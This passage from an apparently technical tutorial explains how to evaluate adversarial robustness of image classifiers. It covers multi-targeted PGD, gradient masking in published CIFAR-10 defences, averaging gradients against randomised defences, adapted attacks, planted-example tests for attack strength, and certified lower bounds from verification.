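3. Run the multi-targeted attack, in case PGD has pushed some images towards a class they can't reach. Target every wrong class if there are about ten, or the nine highest-scoring ones if there are hundreds. Give PGD the same number of gradient evaluations, or the extra computation could explain the difference.
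4. Raise the number of steps, restarts and targets, one at a time, until accuracy stops falling. A full target list is affordable on a small sample even with many classes. For 100 surviving ImageNet images, 999 targets at 100 steps each take about 10 million gradient evaluations.
5. Add an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack, because all the runs so far could fail for the same reason.
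6. Design an attack for this particular defence. Standard attacks know nothing about its unusual parts.
7. Count an image as broken if any attack broke it, and report the steps, restarts, targets, losses and step sizes along with the accuracy. A robust accuracy of 60% after 500 gradient evaluations per image is much weaker evidence than 60% after 180,000.

A defence that Pang and colleagues published in 2019 shows how much the settings matter. It trains several networks together and rewards them for differing in their predictions. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01, making one change after another:

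| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as published, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Several more runs of that attack | 0% |

Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel value by at most ε, half the width of its permitted range. With more and larger steps, accuracy levelled off at 10%, and going beyond 250 steps made no difference. Yet every remaining image had an adversarial example, which the Brendel & Bethge attack found by starting at a misclassified image far from the original and moving towards it along the boundary between right and wrong answers. Levelling off therefore shows only that running the same search for longer won't help.

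### Two networks that misled a standard attack

Croce and Hein tested two CIFAR-10 networks, and different parts of the attack failed on each. Pang and colleagues trained one in 2020 without adversarial examples, and Xiao and colleagues published the other the same year.

| Test | Pang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| Published robust accuracy | 31.4% | 52.4% |
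| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 0.49% | 31.27% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 20.44% |

#### A loss with no gradient

Pang and colleagues assign each class i a fixed vector μᵢ and train the network to produce an output g(x) close to the vector of the right class. The classifier picks the class with the nearest vector, so its logits are

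zᵢ = −‖g(x) − μᵢ‖²

Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. Softmax turns a difference of 200 into a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, but the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the wrong-class probabilities to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy then becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

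The difference of logits used in a multi-targeted attack avoids this problem:

z_t − z_y = 2 g(x) · (μ_t − μ_y) + constant

It contains no exponentials and is linear in the network's output g(x). The DLR loss contains no exponentials either.

Accuracy was 89.48 points lower under targeted DLR than under cross-entropy, but almost all of that difference came from the change of loss. Untargeted DLR accounted for 88.99 points, and adding targets broke 49 more of the 10,000 test images. Comparing only cross-entropy with targeted DLR would therefore wrongly credit the multi-targeted approach with the whole difference.

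Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same defence separately. Dividing the logits by a large constant, a known remedy for vanishing gradients, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then ran a multi-targeted attack that moved g(x) directly towards the vector of each wrong class, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

#### Gradients that mislead

The network by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, which makes the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin between the top logits along a random direction. The margin stayed roughly constant over short stretches and jumped between them, all within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range.

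The gradient at a point describes only the stretch the point lies on, just as the flat step under your feet doesn't show which way a staircase goes up. Changing the target class doesn't help, and nine targeted runs left accuracy slightly higher than five untargeted ones. Square Attack compares the classifier's scores at separate points, so it can detect an overall slope that the gradient misses.

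Tramèr and colleagues adapted PGD to the defence by estimating the slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. This lowered accuracy on another network with the same defence from the published 50.0% to 0.16%. That network also had adversarial training, and would have been far more robust with adversarial training alone.

### Randomised defences

Some defences add a random component, so the same image gives different logits and gradients each time, and a single gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel is +3 on 40% of passes and −1 on the other 60%. The average is +0.6, so the attack should raise the pixel's value, but a sign step based on one pass lowers it 60% of the time. A step based on the average of 20 passes raises it about 87% of the time.

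Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net, a defence that randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. PGD with one gradient per step reduced accuracy to 35%, and averaging 40 gradients per step reduced it to 15%. On a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%.

The attack has to average the gradients at every step. The original evaluation of Mixup Inference, another randomised defence, instead averaged the finished images from several attacks that had each used poor gradients, and reported about 57% accuracy. Averaging the gradients within the attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

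For randomised classifiers, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step and use untargeted losses with one run each. A run of 100 steps takes 2,000 gradient evaluations, and nine targeted runs would take 18,000. They also note that raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the right class, which makes an error more likely to recur when the classifier is run again. In all nine of their tests, cross-entropy gave a lower accuracy than untargeted DLR, by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

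These tests didn't include targeted losses, so they don't show that targets are useless against randomised defences. But against these defences, a multi-targeted attack would need to average its gradients and continue past the first error, which might be due to chance.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, but no single attack would have broken them all. They used multi-targeted attacks on three: an ensemble, a detector and the 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues.

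The ensemble combines many two-class networks, each of which separates one group of classes from the rest. Its code chained exponentials and logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. After Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and switched to the margin loss, accuracy fell from a published 57% to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five runs per class and a check for misclassification after every step, then brought it below 5%, but this helped only because the gradients had been fixed first.

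A standard multi-targeted attack can't handle the defence by Yin and colleagues, which adds a separate detector for each class. After the classifier chooses a class, that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. An altered image must therefore make the classifier choose a wrong class and also get past the detector for that class. The standard attack only maximises z_t − z_y, which doesn't include the detectors' outputs.

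Yin and colleagues had tried to fool the classifier and all the detectors at once, which is harder than necessary. If the attack has a fixed target class t, the only detector it has to fool is the one for t. Tramèr and colleagues raised the classifier's score for t and that detector's score together, repeated this for every wrong class, and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Fixing the target made the attacker's goal easier to write as a loss, a benefit unrelated to local peaks.

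Tramèr and colleagues warn against reusing such attacks as templates because, they argue, someone can build a defence that stops any given attack without being robust. AutoAttack only partly succeeded on two of the four defences that both studies tested, although the adapted attacks broke them completely. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can test every defence thoroughly. The later tool by Yao and colleagues automates part of the work but can only combine the components it contains.

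### Planting an adversarial example

One way to find out whether an attack is too weak is to run it on a classifier that certainly has errors. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a classifier from the defence itself. For each test image, they proceed as follows:

1. They sample random points well inside the permitted set and others on its edge.
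2. They run all of these through the defended network and record the values that reach its last layer.
3. They train a new last layer with only two classes, one for the original image and the inner points and one for the points on the edge. If the layer can't separate them perfectly, they skip the image.
4. They run the defence's own attack on the new network, starting from the original image.

Every point on the edge is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If this random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is good.

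The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. One, used by Sarkar and colleagues, scored 0.04 because a bug let some layers keep updating their internal statistics during the attack, which changed the network. Fixing the bug and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score. On the real defence, the corrected attack lowered robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

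Two flawed evaluations still passed. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the predicted class instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. This bug has no effect on the modified network, where those two classes are always the same. The other was of FeaScatter, Zhang and Wang's 2019 network, where random points alone succeeded on more than 75% of images.

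The test also can't check how a multi-targeted attack chooses its targets, because the modified network has only one incorrect class. On that network, a multi-targeted attack is the same as PGD on the margin loss. A pass is evidence that the gradients, step sizes and code work, but the test can't detect a target list that is too short or a PGD attack that follows the wrong class. The targeted DLR loss needs at least four logits, so it can't run on the modified network without changes. A version of the test with several incorrect classes, only one of them reachable, would also check the choice of targets.

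### Automated screening for gradient masking

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, presents software that screens a network for gradient masking before running expensive attacks. It computes three quantities and raises a warning if at least two are above their thresholds:

- the average length of the loss gradient over the test images;
- the difference between the results of white-box and black-box attacks;
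- the sensitivity of the gradient to noise.

Talluri reports that the screen detected 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients (92%). But he chose the gradient-length threshold of 0.1 to reach that rate on those same set-ups, so the figure may not hold for new defences. All the networks in the experiments were trained on CIFAR-10.

The gradient-length measure is also doubtful because it treats long gradients as the warning sign. The problem with the 2020 network by Pang and colleagues was vanishing gradients, whose average length would fall below the threshold. Comparing attacks would be more useful there, since Square Attack left the network with 35.82% accuracy and Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left it with 89.48%.

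The measure can also raise false alarms. In a test of ten networks, it flagged one by Wong and colleagues, which had an average gradient length of 0.14. Croce and Hein had found that targeted Auto-PGD lowered that network's accuracy to 43.22%, while Square Attack lowered it only to 53.32%, so its gradients evidently do help an attacker. Among the ten networks, those with longer gradients mostly had lower robust accuracy, which one would expect even without masking, because the loss rises faster when the gradient is long. A warning from the software justifies a closer look, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a test is sound.

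### How a proof limits what attacks can miss

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof can give a lower bound. For each wrong class t, a verification program calculates an upper bound U_t on the gap z_t − z_y across the permitted set. If every U_t is negative, no permitted change can cause an error, and the image counts as verified. The verified accuracy is the share of test images that are verified.

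A failed proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. Suppose a network computes two inner values, h₁ = d and h₂ = 1 − d, where the attacker can choose any d from 0 to 1, and the gap for the only wrong class is h₁ + h₂ − 1.5. The two values always add to 1, so the gap is always −0.5 and the image is safe. A simple program that bounds each value separately would allow both to be 1 at once, so it would calculate U_t = 0.5 and fail to verify the image.

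Croce and Hein give lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues at ε = 0.3. Its verified accuracy is 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so AutoAttack failed to find an existing adversarial example for at most 64 of the 10,000 test images.

The targeted DLR attack alone left accuracy at 94.88%. It missed at least 92 images that have adversarial examples, because other attacks in the ensemble broke them, and at most 156. We could not know that upper limit without the proof.

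Few defences allow such a tight comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained their network with verification in mind, and it was also the most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests. On harder datasets, however, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that defences with proofs were still less robust than adversarial training. The verification software also has to be correct. Talluri notes that SoundnessBench, a benchmark for such programs, exposed bugs in three established ones.
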